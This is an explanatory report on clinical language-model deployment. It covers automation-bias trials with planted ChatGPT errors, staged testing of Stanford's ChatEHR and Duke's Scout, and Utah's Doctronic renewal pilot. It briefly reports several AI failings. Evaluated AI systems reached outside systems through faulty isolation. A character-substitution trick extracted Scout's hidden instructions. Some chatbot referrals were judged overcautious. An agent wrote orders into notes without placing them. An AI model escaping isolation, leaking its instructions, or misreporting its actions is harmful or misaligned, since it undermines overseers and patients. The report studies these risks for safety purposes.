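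Responsibility is a better argument for giving doctors explanations. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, partly because they may be liable for acting on it. It also finds existing explanation methods somewhat unsatisfactory. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, patient advocates and others at the Texas Medical Center. Participants were split on whether the clinician should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI.

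The two sides mean partly different things by "reason." A doctor who tells the dizzy patient to halve her tablet needs medical reasons, such as a low blood pressure reading and a guideline that allows the smaller dose. These can justify the advice even if the model reached it some other way, and the doctor can check them in the record. An account of the model's internal workings would be more useful for predicting which other patients it will get wrong.

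Ghassemi and her co-authors are therefore probably right that an explanation cannot replace validation, but physicians still have good grounds to demand medical reasons they can check. Those reasons can protect patients only if doctors check them and are willing to reject them. The physicians who used CORA had the passages in front of them and were not working through an inbox, yet they still accepted some passages that could not have justified the answer.

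## Does training staff in AI literacy reduce errors?

No published trial appears to have compared clinicians trained in AI literacy with untrained ones, so it is not known whether training helps them catch a language model's errors. Trained physicians can still be misled. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course did much worse when some of ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

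### What a course contains

The course in Pakistan covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The same researchers ran a companion trial with similar training, for which Akhtar (2025) registered a minimum of ten hours in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. According to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the work, the physicians completed 20 hours, which included how to recognise AI errors.

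Hospital programmes can be more informal. Arnett, writing in the trade magazine 24×7, reports that Stanford Medicine Children's Health has an internal guide called "large language models 101" and holds "prompt-a-thons", where staff try prompting techniques and compare approaches. Boston Children's Hospital gives staff a library of about 450 prompts to copy and adapt. Keith Morse, the physician in charge of informatics at the Stanford hospital, says there is no substitute for experience. But 5% of users accounted for half of all conversations with the hospital's chatbot, so most staff may be getting little practice.

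Much of this training teaches staff to get useful text from a model, and better prompts can prevent some errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who put one false detail into each of 300 written cases. Six models repeated or elaborated on it in 66% of their outputs on average, and a more careful prompt cut this to 44%. But a doctor who opens a drafted reply to a portal message usually hasn't written the prompt, and needs to be good at checking the draft instead.

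A doctor may know that models leave things out and still not notice that a reply to the dizzy patient doesn't mention fainting. To notice the omission, the doctor has to think about what the reply should contain before reading the draft. A lecture can teach doctors that models omit things, but making this check a habit probably takes practice on drafts with known errors, followed by feedback on what they missed.

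Checking a chatbot's answer also requires medical knowledge that a course on AI doesn't teach. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, asked chatbots whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. Several answered yes, although this placement can increase the risk of burns. A nurse who knows that chatbots make mistakes might well accept that answer if they don't know where the electrode should go.

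### The trial in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues ran their trial between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that 44 AI-trained physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional references and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a model released in 2024. The researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

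Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which study group each came from. According to *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the score covered the same parts of a physician's reasoning as the one in the research team's later traffic-light trial.

Physicians who received some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9 in the journal version and 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

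These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed suggestions. If the flawed suggestions had no effect on the other three cases, the adjusted drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. But a physician who spotted one error might have started to distrust good suggestions too, in which case part of the drop came from the unflawed cases.

A rough check of the preprint's figures cannot confirm the assumption that the group given flawed suggestions did as well as the other group on the three unflawed cases. Scores varied more in the group given flawed suggestions, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. If the assumption holds, and the two groups' scores on the unflawed cases had the same spread, this group's scores on the flawed cases must have averaged about 62%, with a standard deviation of about 35. Those values are plausible, and would mean that the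 errors badly damaged some answers and hardly affected others. But a smaller drop spread over all six cases could produce the same totals.

The effect on physicians who read the flawed suggestions may have been larger. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points.

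Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison group received good advice. A physician who recognised and ignored a bad suggestion could therefore score lower than that group without having been misled, simply for lack of good advice. This effect could be sizeable, since access to the same model raised scores by 27.5 points in the companion trial, about as much as the estimated drop on flawed cases. The two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the drop came from being misled.

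Physicians in the trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while clinicians in the Groningen study spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each patient message. Trained physicians may therefore do worse in a busy inbox, where errors are also much rarer.

### The missing untrained group

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. Measuring that would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians in each of two arms.

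| | Suggestions without planted errors | Suggestions with errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested |

The trained physicians lost 14 points, but how much training helped depends on how many points untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 25, training prevented 11 points of the loss, and if they would have lost 14, it prevented none. Training may even have increased the loss, because a course that teaches physicians to use a model may also encourage them to rely on it.

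Such a trial would be feasible. If flawed suggestions lowered scores by 21 points among untrained physicians and 14 points among trained ones, and scores varied as much as they did in the NEJM AI trial, testing about 180 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All of them could still receive the training, because the researchers could test half before the course and the rest after it.

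The companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also included only physicians who had taken the course, so it did not measure the effect of the training. It tested how much the model helps trained physicians by randomly giving half of them access to GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

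The researchers nevertheless conclude that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". The 2024 American trial by Goh and colleagues is weak evidence for this conclusion. Its physicians received no specific guidance on using GPT-4 and gained only 2 points, but they scored 74% without the model, so they had less room to improve.

One reasonable argument for training is that the American physicians also achieved a smaller share of the improvement available to them. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so they gained about a ninth of the available 18 points. GPT-4o alone beat the Pakistani physicians who used it by 11.5 points, so they gained roughly 70% of the available points. However, the physicians, cases and model versions differed between the trials. Training is also not the only possible explanation, because physicians in the experiment by Everett and colleagues came close to the model's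 own score using a system designed for collaboration.

LUMS also reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi says involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Cases like these might be good teaching material because they would show physicians where their own judgement is most likely to be better than the model's.

The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues also enrolled only trained physicians. No trial therefore directly supported the European Union's original duty on organisations to promote AI literacy, at least as a way to help clinicians catch a language model's errors.

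### Studies of students and volunteers

Researchers have compared trained and untrained people outside medicine. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT-4o, half of which was wrong.

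| Response to the advice | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong advice to a 13-point rise. The increase in the rejection of correct advice was statistically significant.

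Overall, students who read the longer text correctly chose whether to trust ChatGPT 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. These figures would be 63% for those who read the longer text and 79% for the others if only 5% of the advice had been wrong, which is closer to what a hospital would hope for, and students had accepted good advice and rejected bad advice at the same rates. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In a clinic, that could lead to more harmful overrides of good advice.

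Reading a text for about four minutes is very different from taking a 20-hour course, and solving maths puzzles is different from practising medicine. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice, although neither used a language model. In a third study they cite, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But the researchers had not assigned clinicians to become familiar with machine learning, and agreeing with an AI is not always a mistake.

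*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that pupils who attended a training workshop at one school handled a language model's help with science problems better than pupils who did not. Class schedules determined who attended, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with.

A warning may provide some of the benefit of a training course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked volunteers to classify images of tissue from patients with an invented disease, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Volunteers followed the wrong suggestions less often if they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made them less likely to keep repeating the AI's bias after the help stopped.

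Even with a warning, volunteers who had the AI's help made more errors than those who worked alone. The task was easy without help, so the result does not show that physicians with hard cases would do better without a model. But the warning was much cheaper than a course, and a hospital could display one beside every draft.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. Students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The students who did worst at first improved the most, probably in part because they had the most room to improve.

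Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI's influence higher than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion, which could show students where the chatbot misled them. All the students had heard the lecture, so the study can't show whether the lecture protected any of them.

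### How long training lasts, and what happens in real care

No study of clinicians appears to have measured how long the benefits of AI literacy training last. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested pupils two days after their workshop and calls for research on retention. The students in the Estonian experiment started the puzzles straight after reading. Complacency could weaken the effect over time, so a hospital that trains staff once a year would need to know whether they still check carefully after eleven months of mostly correct drafts. Models also change, so advice about typical errors may go out of date.

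The nearest evidence from real care comes from hospital nurses in Romania who used an AI early-warning system, not a language model. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses who knew more about the legal rules for AI were much more likely to use the system as their hospital's procedures required. Nurses with earlier training in AI governance also followed the procedures more often, but this link weakened once the researchers accounted for legal knowledge.

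The link could have weakened even if training helped, because adjusting for knowledge would hide any effect that training had by increasing nurses' knowledge. But the link was also not statistically significant in a separate weighted analysis. The researchers measured everything at one time in one hospital, so they could not tell whether training improved practice or whether careful nurses were more likely to seek training. Nurses who follow the procedure may also still miss errors.

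### Feeling better informed

Hospitals often evaluate courses by asking staff whether they feel more confident or found the training useful. Their answers can help improve a dull or confusing course, but they are weak evidence that patients are safer.

The Estonian experiment shows how such a survey could mislead a hospital. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but the text did not clearly reduce their acceptance of wrong advice and led them to reject more of the correct advice.

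A better evaluation would measure what share of planted errors staff catch before the course, soon after it and several months later. Most of the drafts they review would be correct, so that a doctor could not score well just by distrusting everything.

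## What does testing in a restricted technical environment show?

Testing in a restricted environment reveals a model's errors before they can affect patients, but it shows much less about whether clinicians notice the errors that remain. ChatEHR, a tool that lets Stanford's clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, made about 2.5 unsupported claims per summary in its pilot and almost as many after launch. The published results don't include the number of these claims that clinicians caught.

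### From copied records to daily use

A hospital can relax the restrictions on a model in five steps, and different errors can appear at each one.

| Step | Errors that can appear | Errors that cannot appear, or are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic or de-identified records | Invented facts, omissions, poor reasoning | Wrong orders, problems with live data |
| Simulated record system | Wrong, missing or unnecessary orders | Late results, conflicting changes by other staff |
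| Silent mode on live cases | Failures caused by new kinds of patients or data | Clinicians trusting bad output or rejecting good output |
| Read-only access for a few users | Badly worded questions, misread answers | Rare failures, orders placed by the model |
| Wider use with logs and an off switch | Rare failures, problems after a model update | Errors that no user notices |

De-identified records are an easy place to start testing. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) contains 2,931 questions from clinicians for a model to answer from such records. Some of the questions have no answer in the record, which tests whether a model reports finding nothing or makes something up. But the model only answers questions, so the test can't show what it would do if it could place orders.

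### Letting the model place orders

A simulated record system works like a hospital's real one, but orders placed in it are not carried out. *MedAgentBench* (2025) uses such a system, with 300 tasks and profiles of 100 patients that contain more than 700,000 records. According to *Medmarks* (2026), two internal medicine physicians wrote the tasks, which include adjusting a dose of potassium. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that the best of the 12 models tested at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Those models are now long out of date, and most of the tasks took only one step.

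*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from real electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. In each of its 100 tasks, the model has to search a patient's record, decide what to do, place any orders and write up the case, which takes an average of 27 actions. Software then checks whether the right orders are in the record, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing.

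The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. These scores date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. The scoring is also strict, because a model must pass every checkpoint in a task and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. A model with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about 46% of tasks of that length.

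GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three attempts. If it had a 46.3% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 10% of them. The model therefore seems to succeed reliably on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. A hospital could allow it to do only the kinds of task it does reliably, provided the hospital can identify them in advance. Treatment planning was generally the hardest kind of task for the models.

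Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints. The model rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion, but it often left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When it failed to carry out an action, it had usually described the correct order in its note but never placed it. A test that graded only the note would miss this error, and a physician who read only the note might assume, for example, that a scan had been booked.

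### What a simulated record leaves out

PhysicianBench uses altered versions of real records, so they keep some of the originals' irregularities. But physicians reviewed each task until its instructions were clear and matched the record, and only the model can change the record during the test. In a hospital, requests can be vague, and a colleague may stop a drug while the model is working on the case.

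According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), ChatEHR's developers first took data from a reporting database that updated only once a night, but clinicians needed current information. A test on a fixed copy of the record would not have revealed the delay. The developers tried adding live messages, which proved hard to maintain, then switched to FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data.

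Some of Stanford's data, such as referral records and information about organ transplants, is not in FHIR format and needs separate handling. PhysicianBench uses FHIR throughout, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still overlook a patient's transplant in a real hospital because its software never retrieved that part of the record.

*EHR-MCP* (2025) tested how well language models could retrieve information about patients with infectious diseases from a real hospital's record system. The models were nearly perfect at simple lookups but had trouble with complex ones, where they had to specify the search correctly and interpret the results.

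### Running the model without showing its output

According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent mode exposes a model to the real mix of patients and working conditions, which older data may not represent.

*The silent trial* shows how much difference this can make, although it tested an image model rather than a language model. The model predicted which infants had a blocked and swollen kidney. Researchers measured its accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen affected patient above an unaffected one. The AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent mode, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent tests.

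Language models could fail in a similar way if, for example, a hospital changed its note templates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests running language models that grade clinical text in silent mode as an intermediate step before hospitals use them more widely.

Duke University Health System made a comparable check before using a language model for discharge summaries. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating the discharge task found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The team told the model to copy medication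 details word for word and not to calculate doses, and later extended this rule to all of Scout's users. No incorrect total from the task entered a patient's chart.

Scout had done well in a randomised trial in late 2025, where a manual review of 187 of its claims found no invented content. That result could not rule out the dose error, which came from adding up real doses incorrectly. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on each new task, even when it has passed tests on others.

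Silent mode can't show how clinicians would react to the output. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital service evaluated X-ray software while hiding its findings from radiologists. Automation bias therefore could not affect patients, but the evaluation could not measure it either. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a useful step before randomised trials.

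Silent mode also suits a fixed task better than a chatbot, because a hospital can silently generate a discharge summary for every patient but can't predict what clinicians will ask a chatbot. Stanford later identified 849 clusters of medical tasks in ChatEHR's logs, and ChatEHR's developers concluded that no set of benchmarks could cover every use in advance.

### ChatEHR from pilot to launch

ChatEHR began as a sandbox in April 2023. All its requests to language models go through one gateway on a server run by Stanford. The gateway controls authorisation, keeps logs and monitors use. The chat tool uses the clinician's login and the patient chart that is already open, so clinicians should not be able to use it to open records they couldn't otherwise see. According to Stanford HAI, the platform has read access to patient data, so the model should not be able to prescribe a drug by itself,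 though an error in the chat can still mislead a clinician.

The first pilots, in 2024, used fixed tasks. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the summaries prepared for visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only an eighth of the drafts of nurses' shift summaries were. Some of the unusable output resulted from the prompts and the choice of data, which the team could refine before wider use.

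The chat tool's pilot started with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to 150 by June. Stanford then offered the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians on 9 September, after asking them to watch a training video with instructions to verify the output. Shah and colleagues checked samples of summaries from before and after the launch.

| Result | July 2025, before launch | September to December 2025, after launch |
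|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Claims with no support in the record, per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claims that contradicted the record, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim of either kind | 44% | 50% |

The pilot predicted the later error rate well, so Stanford launched ChatEHR knowing that an average summary contained more than two unsupported claims. About 30% of the 23,633 responses in the later period were summaries, and these averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each, so clinicians received about 16,500 such claims in 12 weeks. Many may have been trivial, but the common types included wrong numbers and events in the wrong order, which can matter a great deal.

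These counts are also uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the summaries. It compared parts of each summary with similar passages retrieved from the record, so it could have marked a true claim as unsupported if the search missed the relevant passage. It also checked only what the summary included, so a summary that left out a patient's cancer could still get a perfect score.

Only about 5% of users left feedback, so their ratings are weak evidence of how many errors clinicians noticed. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and suggest monitoring how often they open the source documents. That would show whether clinicians looked, but they could open the right note and still miss the error. Whether they catch errors matters more as use grows. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

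### Problems that take many users to find

A small pilot will probably miss rare failures. If an error occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a pilot of 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of producing it. Scout's users ran 80,465 tasks in 11 months, which would produce about 80 such errors at that rate.

Duke found a rare defect of this kind while testing Scout in May 2026. Part of the software that searched the record could fail midway through a task and leave the model to write its answer without any evidence. Scout checked for evidence too early to catch this failure. The team moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests to run before each new version goes live.

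Scout became available through the record system to 8,306 clinicians' accounts on 9 July 2026, after users had completed a course that took about 11 minutes. Users can save their own prompts as reusable tasks, and Duke asks for more evidence as more people share a task. For a group of up to about five users, the task must be accurate, complete and relevant in over 85% of at least five patient cases. With five cases, this means all five must succeed, but a task that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five about one time in 20. For a group of up to about 20, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Even 30 perfect runs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

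These small tests can rule out a poor task, but they can't show that a task is safe. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Only two of the 752 saved tasks that clinicians used had been approved for the whole health system.

After launch, Duke can use logs to trace which users a defect may have affected. Stanford reruns the test set for each fixed task when a model changes or its supplier withdraws it. In Arnett's article, the radiologist Felix Busch advises hospitals to ask suppliers whether they can keep a model version fixed, test updates and reverse them. A single gateway should also make it easier to switch off a faulty model everywhere at once after someone notices the fault.

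### Privacy and clinical safety are separate benefits

Duke's security review, from January to April 2026, examined whether patient data could leave the health system or cross from one patient's record to another's. Testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. They found that an unusual way of substituting characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than intended, and that the logs needed independent verification. The team fixed both problems before the wider launch.

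The review did not check whether Scout's clinical answers were correct. It ended with security approval on 3 April, and clinicians discovered the dose errors the same month.

Keeping a model on a hospital's own computers helps the hospital control where patient data goes, but gives no assurance that the model's answers are right. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes a one-month pilot of this arrangement at a European university hospital, in which 28 physicians started more than 400 conversations.

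In 2026, AI systems under evaluation reached outside systems because their isolation was faulty, so hospitals must also test the isolation. Testers could try to make a clinical model connect to the internet, open another patient's record or place an order without permission.

### Comparing hospitals that stage with those that don't

The Stanford and Duke studies each describe one health system, and neither includes a comparison site that skipped the staging. Yeh and colleagues also lacked a complete record of incidents, defined the stages only afterwards and did not establish any effect on safety. The main evidence for staging is therefore the specific defects that the hospitals found before wider use. The dose error is a persuasive example, because it could easily have entered charts if the task had gone straight into daily use. But it doesn't show how many stages a hospital needs or how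 long each should last.

A fair comparison would need several hospitals to adopt the same tool, with a random half running it in silent mode before launch. Independent auditors would then have to check patients' charts the same way at every site. If the comparison relied on each hospital's own error reports instead, the hospitals that had tested most carefully might look the most dangerous because their staff had learned what to look for.

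## What have regulatory sandboxes tested?

Regulatory sandboxes have mostly tested whether physicians agree with the software and whether the regulator's rules are workable. None appears to have measured whether patients do better or worse when a language model acts without a physician's prior approval. Utah's pilot of prescription renewals comes closest because the state plans to phase out prior approval, but physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026.

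### The rules Utah set aside

Doctronic, an American company, runs a chatbot that answers health questions and offers video visits with doctors. Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so the chatbot could not legally renew a prescription. A 2024 law created a state AI office that can relax such rules for one company at a time if the agency that enforces them agrees.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) allows Doctronic's chatbot to authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for a 12-month term. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available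 to the patient.

Another waiver protects the physician named on each renewal. The division won't discipline that physician for relying on the AI, provided he or she has no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, the physician may not know about a renewal when the pharmacy fills it. The waiver covers only discipline by the state, so an injured patient can still sue.

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. The office proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Under the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against AI-related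 claims or cover the cost themselves. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose the patient whose blood pressure tablets make her dizzy is about to run out of them. She opens a Doctronic account, proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers, then searches Surescripts, a national source of dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah.

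Otherwise the chatbot asks what the tablet is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. If she mentions the dizziness, it should refer her to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it back to a doctor. The service charged $4 per renewal in January 2026. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients whom the AI did not clear could have a free video visit with a physician.

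The signed agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list has no controlled substances, injectables or short courses of antibiotics. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in a headache medicine.

The chatbot may not have the patient's full medical record. A dispensing record shows which drugs pharmacies have supplied, but may not show a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If a hospital told the dizzy patient last week to stop her tablets, Surescripts might still list the prescription as active. Unless she mentioned the change, the chatbot could recommend a renewal. Even a careful physician could then approve it if they reviewed only what the chatbot had gathered.

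In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring either the full record or a free telehealth visit before any renewal. It preferred that Doctronic recommend these options and record why patients declined them. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah adults. The office also argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew drugs with limited information. But it conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

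The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is only partly convincing, because the same memorandum says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a blood test for patients who renew the diuretic chlorthalidone.

Information can also fail to reach a patient's usual prescriber. In Drug Topics (2026), a commentator named Nau warned that the prescriber would not learn of a renewal without looking for it.

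### How the state plans to withdraw review

The signed agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Physician review | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | A monthly sample of 5–10% | Rest of the pilot |

The state later made phase one longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

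Early reports gave different impressions of how much the chatbot did alone. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a press release of 6 January, repeatedly called the system autonomous. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement" but reported that doctors were reviewing the first 250 in each medication class. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) explained more clearly that people would oversee the early renewals and the system would work autonomously later.

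About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* confirmed that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. A letter from the state in April repeated this. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (6 July 2026, carried by KSL) reported that doctors were still reviewing all orders and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The word "autonomous" therefore described the plan. The state's published answers do not report that any medication group has left phase one. The first 12-month term ends in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the office.

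Accounts of the next phase also conflict. In Fortune (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz described a random check of 10% of renewals right after the first 250 in each category. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for phase two. The signed agreement requires physicians to review all renewals in that phase. A 10% sample would leave 900 of the next 1,000 renewals unreviewed. The state's April letter supports the agreement's version, which has a clinician review each prescription soon after the AI issues it.

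### A figure from a different task

Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, or all but four. Even if those visits were typical, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 2%.

Urgent care also differs from renewing long-term medication. A clinician treating a sore throat has to diagnose it and choose a treatment, while one renewing a blood pressure tablet has to find out what has changed since it was prescribed. The study's 99.2% is therefore little help in estimating how often the AI would miss a new kidney problem or a drug that a specialist had stopped.

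In the same study, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, so this doesn't contradict the 99.2%, but it shows how much agreement depends on what the researchers compare. According to KSL, the paper had not been independently reviewed. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch.

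### The first five months

In data Utah published in May 2026, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Utah reported the results as percentages, so the table applies them to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 655 |
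| First physician wanted more information | 65 |
| AI referred the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Physician considered the referral overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the imaginary 1,000 requests, both physicians would have wanted more information for about 22 renewals.

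The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, which could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Checking that claim properly requires two physicians to judge the same random sample separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

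The physicians' agreement with the AI also doesn't measure how often they catch its errors. They worked for Doctronic and were reviewing decisions the AI had already made, so automation bias could have led them to approve some bad renewals. Nobody appears to have tested for this by planting errors. The state has begun an independent review of the data, which could show whether outside physicians would have approved the same cases.

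In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had so far rated the risk in the disagreements, which involved 9% of the recommended renewals, as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team had found possible weaknesses by trying to misuse the system, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

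Still, if the same pattern continued in phase two, a physician would have wanted more information on about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the AI sent out. The pharmacy might fill those prescriptions before anyone asked for that information. This could be serious for a patient with failing kidneys, but it may be harmless for a stable patient whose laboratory result is a few weeks late, and delaying her renewal could leave her without tablets.

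Physicians considered 31% of the system's referrals unnecessary, or nearly 9% of all requests. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would save patients some needless visits, but the added approvals would be for requests the system would previously have referred. The first five months of results would not show how well the tuned system handled those requests, so physicians would need to review a new set before the state relied on it.

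### What 250 renewals can prove

By the rule of three, if physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. If physicians caught only 30% of errors, the rate could be as high as about 4%.

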